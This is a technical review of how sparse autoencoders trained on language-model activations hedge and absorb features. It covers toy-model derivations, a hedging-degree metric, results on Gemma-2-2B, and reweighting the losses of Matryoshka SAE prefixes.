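In the independent case, the latent looks undistorted only because the decoder bias is distorted instead. The SAE adds this bias to every reconstruction. In this experiment, the bias learned the missing feature's direction with length 0.2, which is the best constant guess for a feature that equals 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest thinking of the bias as a latent for a feature that is always on and is therefore the parent of every other feature.

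A slight extension of that argument predicts the other cases. Suppose the latent writes the same vector whenever the main feature is present and nothing otherwise. The SAE then reconstructs the missing feature with one of two values, depending on whether the main feature is present. Squared error is lowest when these values equal the missing feature's firing probabilities in the two situations. The bias supplies the probability for when the main feature is absent, and the latent adds the difference. That difference is 0 for independent features, 0.2 for the hierarchy, 0.1 for the positive correlation and −0.1 for the anti-correlation. The signs match those in the trained SAEs.

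The sizes are approximate, because a real latent activates more strongly when the missing feature is also present. For the hierarchy, *Feature Hedging* reports that the child's share of the latent in both the encoder and decoder was about a quarter of the parent's. The eigenvector formula, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, gives a ratio of 0.236.

The sparsity penalty has an uneven effect because of the encoder. When the features are positively correlated, the missing feature sometimes fires without the main one. If the encoder contains some of the missing feature, the latent fires in those cases too, which increases the penalty. With a sparsity coefficient of 0.001 the latent still hedged, but with 0.1 it learned only the main feature. The penalty prevents hedging only if the correlation is weak enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain in reconstruction.

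In a hierarchy, the child feature never fires without its parent, so including it in the parent latent doesn't make the latent fire on any additional input. When features are anti-correlated, the encoder contains a negative component of the missing feature, which can only make the latent fire less. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage either kind of mixing. This is a problem for language models, where most pairs of topics exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

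With a second latent and the same weak penalty of 0.001, the SAEs recovered both features perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Correlation alone therefore does no harm when every feature has a latent and enough latents can be active. Under a strict hierarchy, however, adding the second latent leads to absorption.

### Hedging and absorption

Absorption and hedging both start from features that occur together, and both can affect the same pair of features. Absorption happens when both features have latents, and it comes from the pressure to keep few latents active. Hedging happens when one of the features has no latent. It comes from the reconstruction error and occurs in the toy model even with no sparsity pressure.

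Width therefore has opposite effects on absorption and hedging. A wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb their parents, so shrinking a flat SAE reduces absorption. But shrinking it also increases hedging, because more features are left without their own latents and the remaining latents take in more of them.

Absorption and hedging also affect the latent's encoder and decoder directions differently. Under full absorption, the punctuation latent's encoder direction is $p-c$ and its decoder direction is $p$, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. In the tied toy model, a hedging latent's encoder and decoder directions are both $0.957p+0.290c$, so their similarity is 1. In the SAEs with separate encoders, the child also entered the encoder and decoder directions about equally.

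*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of absorption in families of related words, mistakenly describes hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder. For 50 word families on Pythia-160M, it reports a median similarity of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of each family's most typical latent, and concludes that hedging didn't explain the results. But hedging would produce a high similarity, so this finding can't rule it out and is better evidence against absorption.

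Unlike hedging in a hierarchy, absorption also leaves gaps in where a latent fires. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the mixed latent fires at 0.96 when the parent is alone and at 1.25 when the child is also present. Since the absorption rate measures only these gaps, a Matryoshka SAE could score almost perfectly on it even if its early latents hedged heavily.

### Why early prefixes are exposed

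The loss term for the smallest prefix omits every later latent, just as it omits the child latent in the toy model. For the main Gemma-2-2B SAEs, this means omitting tens of thousands of directions that the SAE learned. If any of these directions correlates with an early latent's feature, the loss term favors tilting that latent.

Allowing too few active latents has the same effect as having too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, and correlated the fifth feature with the other four. With five latents and an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features took in part of the fifth, with a positive sign when the correlation was 0.4 and a negative sign when it was −0.4.

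A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 held at 5, the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features, had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88. Better reconstruction at low L0 is therefore not evidence of cleaner latents, in either a flat or a nested SAE.

The two shortages are separate problems, and a small prefix can have both. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latents of their own. Choosing the right L0 for a prefix would therefore reduce the mixing but not eliminate it.

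The prefix still isn't in quite the same position as a separate narrow SAE, because its latents also serve the larger reconstructions. The one-latent calculation extends to this case. Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has $N$ equally weighted prefixes, all of which contain the parent latent, and the child latent is missing from $J$ of them. When the parent fires alone, a tilted latent causes an error in all $N$ reconstructions. When both features fire, the tilt helps only in the $J$ reconstructions without the child latent, because in the others the child latent can fill in whatever remains. The best angle becomes

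$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{J}{N}\cdot\frac{2P_{pc}}{P_p}$$

With the probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and five prefixes:

| Where the child latent enters | $J$ | Angle away from the parent | Child written when only the parent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (separate narrow SAE) | 5 | 16.8° | 0.28 |
| Fifth prefix | 4 | 14.0° | 0.24 |
| Second prefix | 1 | 3.8° | 0.07 |
| First prefix, with the parent | 0 | 0° | 0 |

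The last row doesn't solve the problem, because the pair can still undergo absorption, which the calculation ignores. In the other rows, the larger reconstructions reduce the hedging but never eliminate it.

In the first published toy result, Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on a tree of features and found that its decoder directions matched the true ones nearly one-to-one, "with only small nonzero off-diagonal terms". They drew ten prefix lengths at random for each batch, so a prefix boundary fell between a given parent and child only some of the time. That keeps $J/N$ low, which may explain the close match. Some of the small off-diagonal terms could be hedging, but they didn't analyse those terms.

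The distortion shrinks as the number of children grows. If a parent always comes with exactly one of $n$ equally common children, the best single latent is the average of the activations it fires on, which is $p$ plus $1/n$ of each child. The added part has length $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.5 for four children and 0.1 for a hundred. A broad feature such as "noun" should therefore be distorted less by its thousands of rare children than by a handful of common ones.

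*HiPACE* contains a similar case, a toy model in which each child has the direction $v+\alpha r_i$ and any number of children can fire at once. Here $v$ is the direction the whole family shares and $r_i$ is the child's own. Zhang and colleagues derive a prediction for Matryoshka SAEs by assuming that a one-latent prefix learns $v$ exactly, and they acknowledge in an appendix that this needs an additional condition. The eigenvector calculation shows that without that condition, the best single latent is the average of the child directions. With eight children and $\alpha=0.5$, this average is 10 degrees away from $v$.

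### Why later latents don't undo the mixture

On commas, the full dictionary's comma latent can correct the punctuation latent's output by adding the difference between $p+c$ and that output. On full stops, the comma latent is inactive, so the excess $c$ remains, as in the earlier two-latent example.

Latent strengths cannot be negative, so the comma latent cannot fire at −0.24 to cancel the excess. Every larger prefix reuses the punctuation latent's strength unchanged, so that latent's contribution stays in every sum.

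Another latent could make the correction by firing on punctuation other than commas and writing $-c$, but this would be a poor use of an active latent. With the child latent in the fifth prefix, as in the table above, the correction would remove about 0.055 of squared error, while a latent for an unrelated feature of strength 1 would remove 1. The correction's strength of 0.24 would seldom be among the activations that BatchTopK keeps, so the error remains at full width. In this example the error averages 0.018 per activation, about 3.5% of the average squared length, so hedging probably accounts for part of the reconstruction accuracy that Matryoshka SAEs lose.

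Latents that are already firing can make the correction without another latent having to fire. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, trained several kinds of SAE on a synthetic tree of 20 features, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but its sibling latents had negative components of each other, unlike the true features.

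Hedging would produce that pattern. If the parent latent adds a little of all three child features to the reconstruction, the latent for one child can improve the reconstruction by subtracting the other two. Costa and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, the distortion in early latents passes into later ones and remains uncorrected on tokens where no child latent fires.

They compared these SAEs with one that chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next. This SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the siblings' true relationships as long as the similarity between siblings was low or moderate.

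### Reading, probing and steering with an early latent

Researchers commonly interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. A hedging parent latent fires most strongly where its child is present. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, it activates at 1.25 when both features are present and at 0.96 when only the parent feature is. Someone who read only the top passages would see only commas and mistake a punctuation latent for a comma latent. Sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths would avoid this mistake.

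In the toy model, the parent latent detects the parent feature perfectly, because it fires exactly when that feature is present. Its activation strength is less useful, because it depends on both how strongly the parent is present and whether the child is present. Detection is worse when the features are merely correlated. An encoder that contains 0.29 of a missing feature fires at 0.29 when only that feature is present, which is a false positive unless the threshold removes it. With an anti-correlated feature, the activation drops when both features are present, and a weak instance of the main feature may fall below the threshold.

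The latent's output matters when a researcher intervenes on the model. Setting the mixed latent to zero on a comma removes $1.19p+0.36c$, so an attempt to remove "punctuation" also removes over a third of "comma". Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour. Steering with the mixed latent adds about 0.30 units of $c$ for every unit of $p$, so pushing the model towards punctuation in general also pushes it towards commas.

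This may be tolerable with a single child, since commas are punctuation and the two features often occur together. It is more of a problem when an early latent has many children. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that steering with a mixed latent can activate features that never occur together, such as dog, cat, bird and fish on a single token. If the latent contains negative parts of anti-correlated features, the negative direction may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that this contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they didn't run steering experiments to test it.

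## Adding latents to trained SAEs: how much hedging real dictionaries show

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't compare latents with them as they can in a toy model. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso) therefore introduces an indirect test. If the punctuation latent contains part of "comma" only because "comma" has no latent, then giving "comma" its own latent should remove that part from the punctuation latent.

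### The hedging degree

For the test, the researchers make two copies of a trained SAE with $L$ latents, add $N$ new latents to one copy, and continue training both on the same tokens. Latents keep shifting during training, and the unextended copy shows where they would have ended up without the new ones.

Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of old latent $i$ in the unextended copy and $d_i'$ its direction in the extended copy, both scaled to length 1. The difference $\Delta_i = d_i' - d_i$ is the movement due to the extension. The *hedging degree* is the average distance that the old directions moved along the new ones, less the distance they moved along random directions:

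$$h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Bigl(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\Delta_i\|-\|P_{\text{rand}}\,\Delta_i\|\Bigr)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ projects a vector onto the span of the $N$ new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the span of $N$ random ones.

The toy latent from the previous section, which points along $0.957p+0.290c$, gives a sense of scale. Suppose the extension adds 64 latents, one of which learns $c$ while the others learn unrelated features, and the old latent then becomes exactly $p$. It has moved by 0.290 along the new directions. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random 64-dimensional subspace would capture about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or a sixth, of the length of the latent's change, which is 0.049. Subtracting this baseline, the latent would contribute about 0.24 to the average. A latent unrelated to any of the new features should contribute about zero.

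The formula uses decoder directions because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder unchanged. A change in an old latent's decoder direction is therefore evidence of hedging.

Absorption can still make the test underestimate hedging in a flat SAE. If the new latent absorbs its parent, its decoder direction is $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ instead of $c$. The old latent moves only 0.17 along that direction, and its contribution to the average falls from 0.24 to about 0.13.

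The value of $h$ also depends on $N$. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso chose 64, which is small compared with the space's 2,304 dimensions but large enough to average out the peculiarities of individual latents. On a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, they found that $h$ rose until $N$ reached about 250. It must eventually fall, because 2,304 independent directions would span the whole space, whether learned or random, and the two terms would cancel. So $h$ is suitable for comparing SAEs at the same $N$, but it doesn't measure the total hedging in a dictionary.

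### Results on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. As a check, the researchers also trained SAEs on a second model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, mostly at layer 7. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens of The Pile before the extension, then trained both copies on another 250 million tokens each. One measurement takes 750 million tokens of training in total, so the test requires a lot of compute.

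They tested flat BatchTopK SAEs, normally with $K=25$, and flat SAEs of the older L1 type, which penalise the sum of the latents' strengths and had an L0 of around 50. The SAEs had 8,192 latents, except in experiments that varied the width.

Dictionary width had by far the largest effect on the hedging degree. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It didn't reach zero in any SAE, even at 65,536 latents.

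L0 had a minor effect by comparison across values from about 5 to 200, although very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs. The layer also made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs generally showed more hedging than L1 SAEs, but their levels converged towards the model's last layers.

The effect of width matches the theory, but adding 64 new latents to every SAE probably exaggerates it. That is one new latent for every two old ones in a dictionary of 128 latents, but one for every 1,024 in a dictionary of 65,536. Suppose each new latent removed its feature from ten old latents. In the narrow dictionary, each old latent would lose five feature components on average. In the wide one, fewer than 1% of the old latents would change, so the average loss would be close to zero however much hedging remained. In wide dictionaries, the fixed number of new latents would by itself roughly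 halve $h$ with every doubling of width.

Adding latents in proportion to width would not fix this, because the new directions would soon span the whole activation space. A better measure might consider only the old latents that often fire together with each new latent.

The fixed number of active latents is another complication. With $K=25$, an SAE with 128 latents activates about a fifth of its dictionary on an average token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in toy models that SAEs mix features when L0 is too high for the dictionary's width, as they also do when it is too low. Both hedging and an excessive L0 may therefore have distorted latents in the narrowest BatchTopK SAEs, and a comparison across widths at fixed $K$ can't separate the two effects.

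The claim that hedging never reaches zero depends on the random baseline, which is probably too lenient. Language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others. New latents learn directions in which the activations vary, and random differences between two training runs should lie mostly in those directions too. So even without hedging, the old latents could move more along the new latents than along random directions. A stricter baseline would be the difference, measured along the new latents, between two unextended copies trained on the same data in different orders. The large values in narrow dictionaries would probably still exceed this baseline, but the small values at 65,536 latents might not.

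The difference between SAE types is also hard to interpret. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the L1 penalty removes some hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in their toy model. But the BatchTopK SAEs also had about half the L0 of the L1 SAEs and more than four times the learning rate. The higher learning rate alone could make decoder directions move further.

### The CSS latent and the "rel" latent

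An average over thousands of latents doesn't show what a single latent loses. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked at one case by adding a single latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They again trained the extended and unextended copies for another 250 million tokens.

The new latent learned to fire on references to CSS files in HTML, and its strongest examples included file names such as "bootstrap.min.css". The old latent whose decoder direction had moved furthest away from the new one was latent 3094, which appears to track the HTML attribute `rel`. This attribute specifies what kind of file a page is linking to, which is usually a CSS stylesheet but can also be an icon or a manifest.

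The pair fits the hedging account well. Before the extension, the SAE had no latent for CSS links, so its general link latent could reduce squared error by including some of the CSS direction. Once CSS links had their own latent, the general one lost that component. If the change had been random noise, the most affected of 8,192 latents would be unlikely to be so closely related to the new one.

This is only one pair, and the researchers identified both latents from the examples that activate them most strongly, which can't establish that the CSS feature fires only when the `rel` feature does. A positive correlation alone would produce the same movement, whereas an anti-correlated latent should have moved towards the new direction as it lost its negative component. The case is therefore good evidence that a real latent had mixed in a related feature, but weaker evidence that the two features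 form a strict hierarchy.

### Evidence from Matryoshka prefixes

All of these measurements come from flat SAEs. *Feature Hedging* infers that early Matryoshka prefixes also hedge heavily, since they are narrow. The first prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main Gemma-2-2B experiment has 2,048 latents, within the range where flat SAEs had a high hedging degree. The second prefix, with 6,144 latents, is above that range.

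The inference probably overstates the distortion, because early latents also contribute to the larger reconstructions. In the earlier calculation with five prefixes, the distortion was nearly as large as in a separate narrow SAE if the child's latent entered at the last prefix, but only a quarter as large if it entered at the second. A prefix's similarity to a narrow SAE therefore depends on where the missing features enter, and nobody has measured where they enter in a language model.

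No published study appears to have measured the hedging degree of a Matryoshka prefix directly. The closest is an example in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a post announcing SAEs for three of Google's Gemma models. Their prefixes have 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and the two smallest are much narrower than Gemma-2-2B's activations so that researchers can study the most frequent features. One latent from the first prefix at layer 12 "very noisily" tracks prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. The post suggests that hedging may spoil such latents, but the noise could also result from poor training, an unsuitable L0 or a concept that the model doesn't represent as a single direction.

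Peter and Søgaard's results don't rule out heavy hedging, even though their smallest prefix had the most predictable latents in the dictionary. That prefix had 16,384 latents, so it was not narrow by the standards of these experiments. Their score, like other automated interpretability scores, also would not reveal a distorted decoder direction.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the problem but does not measure it in language-model prefixes. It notes that latents at a given prefix can remain redundant, composed of several concepts or hard to interpret. Hedging would produce composed latents, but absorption also produces them.

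*SAE++* (2026), a study of visual concepts in vision-language models, defines a "prefix semantic mismatch" as how poorly the space spanned by a prefix aligns with the space of concepts that the prefix should capture. The definition uses a simplified linear model of the Matryoshka SAE, in which all decoder directions are perpendicular and each prefix reconstructs an activation by projecting it onto the directions in that prefix. In the toy example with one early latent, the two spaces are the lines along $0.957p+0.290c$ and $p$, which are 16.8 degrees apart.

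The definition captures the components of later-level features that a hedging measure for prefixes should detect. But applying it requires knowing the correct concept space for each level. It also compares whole spaces, so two latents that each mix "noun" and "verb" would count as perfectly aligned if together they spanned both.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that hedging and feature splitting can both occur in narrow SAEs, and that both come from having to reconstruct well under a sparsity constraint. If so, a small prefix can split features as well as hedge. The paper also argues that what matters is how often two features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. This seems to conflict with the toy experiment in which a latent ignored an independent feature.

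The decoder bias may explain the difference, since it took up the missing feature in that experiment. Without a bias, the latent would have reduced squared error by adding part of the missing feature to its output, even though that feature was uncorrelated with the one it tracked. Matryoshka SAEs have a decoder bias, so correlation is probably the better predictor of hedging in them. The synthetic tests in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) fit this view, since stronger correlation between features raised variance explained but slightly reduced how accurately latents detected them.

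Existing methods would allow a direct test on prefixes. A researcher could copy a trained Matryoshka SAE and continue training one copy with the nested loss and the other with only the full-width loss. If the early latents hedge, their decoder directions in the second copy should lose components of features that have latents in later prefixes. The tens of thousands of later latents span the whole activation space, so the researcher would have to compare each early latent with a small set of later ones that often fire alongside it.

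### Why HiPACE's cosine test does not rule out hedging

*HiPACE* is one of the few recent studies to test for hedging in a real dictionary. Zhang and colleagues defined a hedging score as 1 minus the absolute encoder–decoder cosine, and calculated it for 50 word families, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", in a flat TopK SAE with 32,768 latents. The score can't detect a distortion that changes the encoder and decoder directions alike.

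This score is zero for a tied latent, however much of another feature the latent contains, but it does respond to absorption. In the punctuation example, a latent with encoder direction $p-\delta c$ and decoder direction $p$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The reported median of 0.94 corresponds to $\delta\approx0.36$, at which the punctuation latent would still fire on commas at 64% of its normal strength. The lowest reported cosine, 0.59, is close to the 0.58 expected for a parent latent that two children have fully absorbed. Encoders can differ from their decoders for other reasons, such as reducing interference between overlapping features, so these figures don't show that absorption occurred.

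The reported medians are also inconsistent. All 50 cosines are positive, so a median cosine of 0.94 implies a median hedging score of 0.06. *HiPACE* gives 0.014, which would require a median cosine of about 0.986. The largest score, 0.41, matches the smallest cosine.

The error affects what readers can conclude from the paper's main result. Zhang and colleagues measured how much closer the decoder's directions lie to a family's shared direction than to its individual members, and found that this gap correlated with their predicted threshold for absorption. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. Hedging could have influenced this result, because a family latent that mixed in parts of "apple" and "banana" would lie closer to those members, narrowing the gap. In a separate analysis,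 they controlled for the hedging score, and a different correlation stayed at 0.43. That adjustment can't remove the influence of hedging, because the score doesn't measure hedging.

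## Reweighting the nested losses

Giving the short prefixes more weight in the training loss makes their latents hedge more, but giving them less weakens the protection against absorption. A flat SAE gives them no weight, and the standard Matryoshka SAE gives each of them as much weight as the full dictionary. *Feature Hedging* proposes looking for a better weighting between these two.

### One coefficient per prefix

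Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call their version a balance Matryoshka SAE. It multiplies each prefix's loss by its own balance coefficient $\beta_m \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\beta_m\left(\|x-\hat x_m\|^2+\lambda S_m\right)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on those latents, which is zero in a BatchTopK SAE. This is the standard Matryoshka loss when every $\beta_m$ is 1, and the loss of a flat SAE when only the last $\beta_m$ is above zero.

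Lowering the early coefficients should help the full dictionary's reconstruction. To see why, give all the shorter prefixes one coefficient $\beta$ and the full dictionary a weight of 1, and ignore the penalty. Let $I_\beta$ and $O_\beta$ be the summed error of the shorter prefixes and the error at full width, for the weights that minimise $\beta I + O$. For a larger coefficient $\beta'$, each solution is the best one for its own coefficient, so

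$$\beta I_\beta+O_\beta\le\beta I_{\beta'}+O_{\beta'}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta' I_{\beta'}+O_{\beta'}\le\beta' I_\beta+O_\beta$$

Adding these gives $(\beta'-\beta)(I_{\beta'}-I_\beta)\le 0$, so the larger coefficient gives an equal or smaller error in the short prefixes. The left-hand inequality then gives $O_\beta\le O_{\beta'}$, so lowering $\beta$ never makes the full reconstruction worse at the optimum. We can't tell from these inequalities whether the latents improve.

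### Why the two distortions can cancel

Absorption gives the parent latent, punctuation, an encoder direction $p-\delta c$, with a negative amount of "comma", so that it fires less on commas. Hedging adds a positive amount of $c$, so that it fires more on commas. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that with the right coefficient the two amounts can cancel, which would improve the latent.

Suppose an SAE has an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of latent strength. Its first prefix has weight $\beta$ and contains only the punctuation latent, while the full dictionary also contains a comma latent. The punctuation latent's decoder direction is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$. On a full stop, the prefix and the full dictionary both reconstruct best when the punctuation latent fires at $\cos\theta$, minus a small reduction for the penalty. On a comma, the prefix reconstructs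 best when that latent fires at $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$.

In the full dictionary, the comma latent can supply whatever the punctuation latent leaves out, so the squared error there hardly depends on how strongly the punctuation latent fires. Only the penalty matters, and it pushes the strength down. The encoder's component along $c$ is the difference between the latent's strength on commas and on full stops. For a small penalty, minimising the total loss gives

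$$e_c\approx\sin\theta-\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}$$

The first term is hedging and the second is absorption. With $\lambda=0.05$ and the earlier probabilities (0.3 for the parent alone, 0.1 for both), $e_c$ is about +0.14 at $\beta=1$ and about −0.2 at $\beta=0.1$. It crosses zero near $\beta=0.3$.

The decoder has no such crossing point. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction at $p$, so it doesn't offset the tilt. Lowering $\beta$ shrinks the tilt, because a smaller share of the loss then omits the comma latent, but some tilt remains at any $\beta$ above zero. At the balance point in this example, the punctuation latent fires equally strongly on commas and full stops, but its decoder direction is still about 4.5 degrees from $p$. Balancing should therefore help someone who uses an early latent as a detector more than someone who steers with it.

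### A toy with one parent and three children

An earlier version of *Feature Hedging*, published as a blog post, showed the problem that balancing addresses in a toy model. The model had 20 perpendicular features, including three parents with three mutually exclusive children each. The Matryoshka SAE had equally weighted prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The three latents in the first prefix learned the three parents, but each also contained parts of the children.

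For the balancing experiment, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used a smaller toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent fires with probability 0.25. Each of its three children fires with probability 0.15 when the parent fires and never otherwise. The SAE has four latents. Its only short prefix contains just the first latent, and the loss for that prefix is weighted by a coefficient $\beta$.

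When trained with $\beta=0$, the parent latent's encoder took on negative components of all three children. Full absorption would stop the parent latent from firing whenever any child is present, which is about 39% of the parent's appearances if the children fire independently. Another version cut the gradient from the full reconstruction to the first latent, so that this latent learned only from its own prefix's error. This is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, and the encoder took on positive components of the children. With $\beta=0.25$, the components roughly cancelled, and the result was close to the true features.

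The earlier eigenvector calculation extends to three children if the child latents repair the full reconstruction whenever a child is present. It gives the remaining tilt of the parent's decoder:

| $\beta$ | Angle away from the parent | Component of each child |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (gradient cut) | 16.4° | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10.1° | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 4.5° | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0° | 0 |

So most of the improvement in the decoder between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ comes simply from hedging less. The cancellation happens only in the encoder.

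Two choices in the experiment favored the method. First, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso started every SAE from the correct solution and then trained it on 100 million samples. They did this to build intuition, and so that each version would learn the same latents in the same order. The result shows that the correct dictionary is nearly stable at $\beta=0.25$, but not that training from random weights would find it. Second, they gave the short prefix exactly as many latents as there were parents, a number nobody knows for a language model.

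A third simplifying assumption is that the children are equally common. The researchers dropped it in a second toy model, where the children fire with probabilities 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 when the parent is present. They adjusted $\beta$ by hand and found that 0.17 worked best, but the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child still slightly absorbed the parent.

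No single value of $\beta$ works for every child. In the formula for $e_c$, the tilt towards a child grows with how often that child accompanies the parent, but the absorption term, $\lambda/2\beta$, is the same for every child, because the saving in penalty and the extra error in the short prefix both occur only on tokens where the child is present. The more common the child, the lower the $\beta$ it needs.

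The approximation also gets the details roughly right. A penalty of $\lambda\approx0.023$ would put the first toy model's balance point at 0.25. With the same penalty and $\beta=0.17$, the second toy model's parent encoder should contain about +0.10 of the most common child, almost none of the middle one and −0.06 of the rarest.

Real features are likely to be even harder to fit with one coefficient. "Noun" has thousands of children with very different frequencies, most of them rare. A coefficient that suits a typical child would leave the parent latent hedging towards the few common ones.

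### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso then trained balance Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used BatchTopK SAEs with $k=40$, 500 million training tokens, and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Tuning five coefficients separately would have taken too many runs, so they set each coefficient to the next larger prefix's coefficient times a single multiplier. The full dictionary always had a coefficient of 1. A multiplier of 0.75 gives coefficients of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, a multiplier of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and a multiplier of 0 gives a flat SAE.

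They trained ten SAEs from different random seeds at each multiplier, which makes this one of the better replicated experiments on Matryoshka SAEs. Besides the SAEBench scores, they built a probing test from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of sentences tagged by part of speech, to check whether a single latent can pick out, for example, determiners, plural nouns or pronouns. Such general concepts should have latents in the earliest prefixes, where absorption and hedging should affect them most.

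A Matryoshka SAE with a multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both a flat SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and still scored well on absorption. SCR, however, improved at higher multipliers. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing, and write that they don't fully understand the discrepancy.

The two scores may conflict because they treat spillover differently. TPP subtracts the damage done to other classes, so a latent that writes parts of several concepts scores lower. In SCR, a gender latent that also contains parts of more specific gendered features might remove more of the bias at once, and the score falls only if this also damages the information about professions. Nobody has tested this explanation. Chanin's later audit advised against using either score, so the conflict matters less, and the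 TPP result is only weak evidence for 0.75.

That leaves sparse probing, which was the most reliable test in the audit, and feature splitting. Both scores depend on when latents fire, so changes to the encoder alone could improve them. No score in the experiment directly measures whether the early decoder directions became cleaner.

It is also uncertain whether cancellation caused the improvement. In an L1 SAE, each small reduction in the parent latent's strength slightly lowers the penalty, which allowed the smooth balance in the toy. In a BatchTopK SAE, reducing the strength has no sparsity benefit until it falls below the cutoff and another latent takes the parent's place. The parent latent might then be completely absorbed by some children and hedge towards others, with a multiplier of 0.75 giving the best mix of the two faults. The scores can't distinguish this from cancellation within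 each latent.

The best multiplier probably also depends on the settings. At a lower L0, fewer latents can be active on each token and the pressure towards absorption is greater, so the early prefixes should need more weight. The experiment covers only one L0, one layer and one set of prefixes.

### What the earlier ablations changed

Bussmann and colleagues had already tried unequal weights and decided against them. They ran their ablations at the same layer but on fewer tokens (200 million), mostly with SAEs of 65,536 latents.

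In their weighted variant, Bussmann and colleagues weighted each prefix's loss in proportion to the number of latents it adds to the previous prefix. If the prefixes contain 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, for example, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This improved downstream loss over the equally weighted version, to about the level of a flat BatchTopK SAE, but made absorption and SCR worse. Since the gap in downstream loss also shrank with longer training and higher L0, they concluded that the equal weights were worth keeping.

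Bussmann and colleagues also changed the number of prefixes, which shifts the balance even when all the weights are equal. With three equally weighted terms, the full reconstruction gets a third of the total weight. With five it gets a fifth, and with ten only a tenth. The first prefix also differed in size, with 8,192 latents in the three-prefix version, 2,048 in the standard five-prefix version and 384 in the ten-prefix version. Using three prefixes improved downstream loss but worsened absorption and SCR. Using ten improved absorption slightly but made downstream loss and automated interpretability much worse. They considered five a reasonable compromise and did not think the exact number was critical.

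Another variant stopped the gradients between levels, so that no group of latents was trained on the errors of larger prefixes. It is the language-model counterpart of setting $\beta$ to infinity in the toy model. Early latents are then not trained to reduce errors that appear only in the larger reconstructions, so they should hedge as much as the latents of a separate narrow SAE. The results were consistent with this prediction, since absorption improved at low L0 while downstream loss, sparse probing and SCR all got worse. Bussmann and colleagues dropped the variant because of these scores, at a time when hedging wasn't a known problem, but they left open the possibility that better metrics might show some benefit.

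| Change from five equally weighted prefixes | Downstream loss | Absorption | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to new latents | Better, close to flat | Worse | Worse |
| Gradients stopped between levels | Worse | Better at low L0 | Worse |
| Three prefixes | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Ten prefixes | Much worse | Slightly better | No difference noted |

Downstream loss and absorption change as expected from the weights. Shifting weight to the full dictionary improves its reconstruction but weakens the protection of general latents, while stopping the gradients or adding prefixes does the opposite. SCR doesn't follow this pattern, since it got worse both with stopped gradients and with less weight on the short prefixes.

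Drawing prefix sizes at random is another way of setting the weights. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) writes the Matryoshka objective as an average over prefix sizes, weighting each size's error by the probability of drawing that size. The weight that protects a parent latent from a given child is then the probability that a prefix ends between the two, which is higher for pairs further apart in the dictionary.

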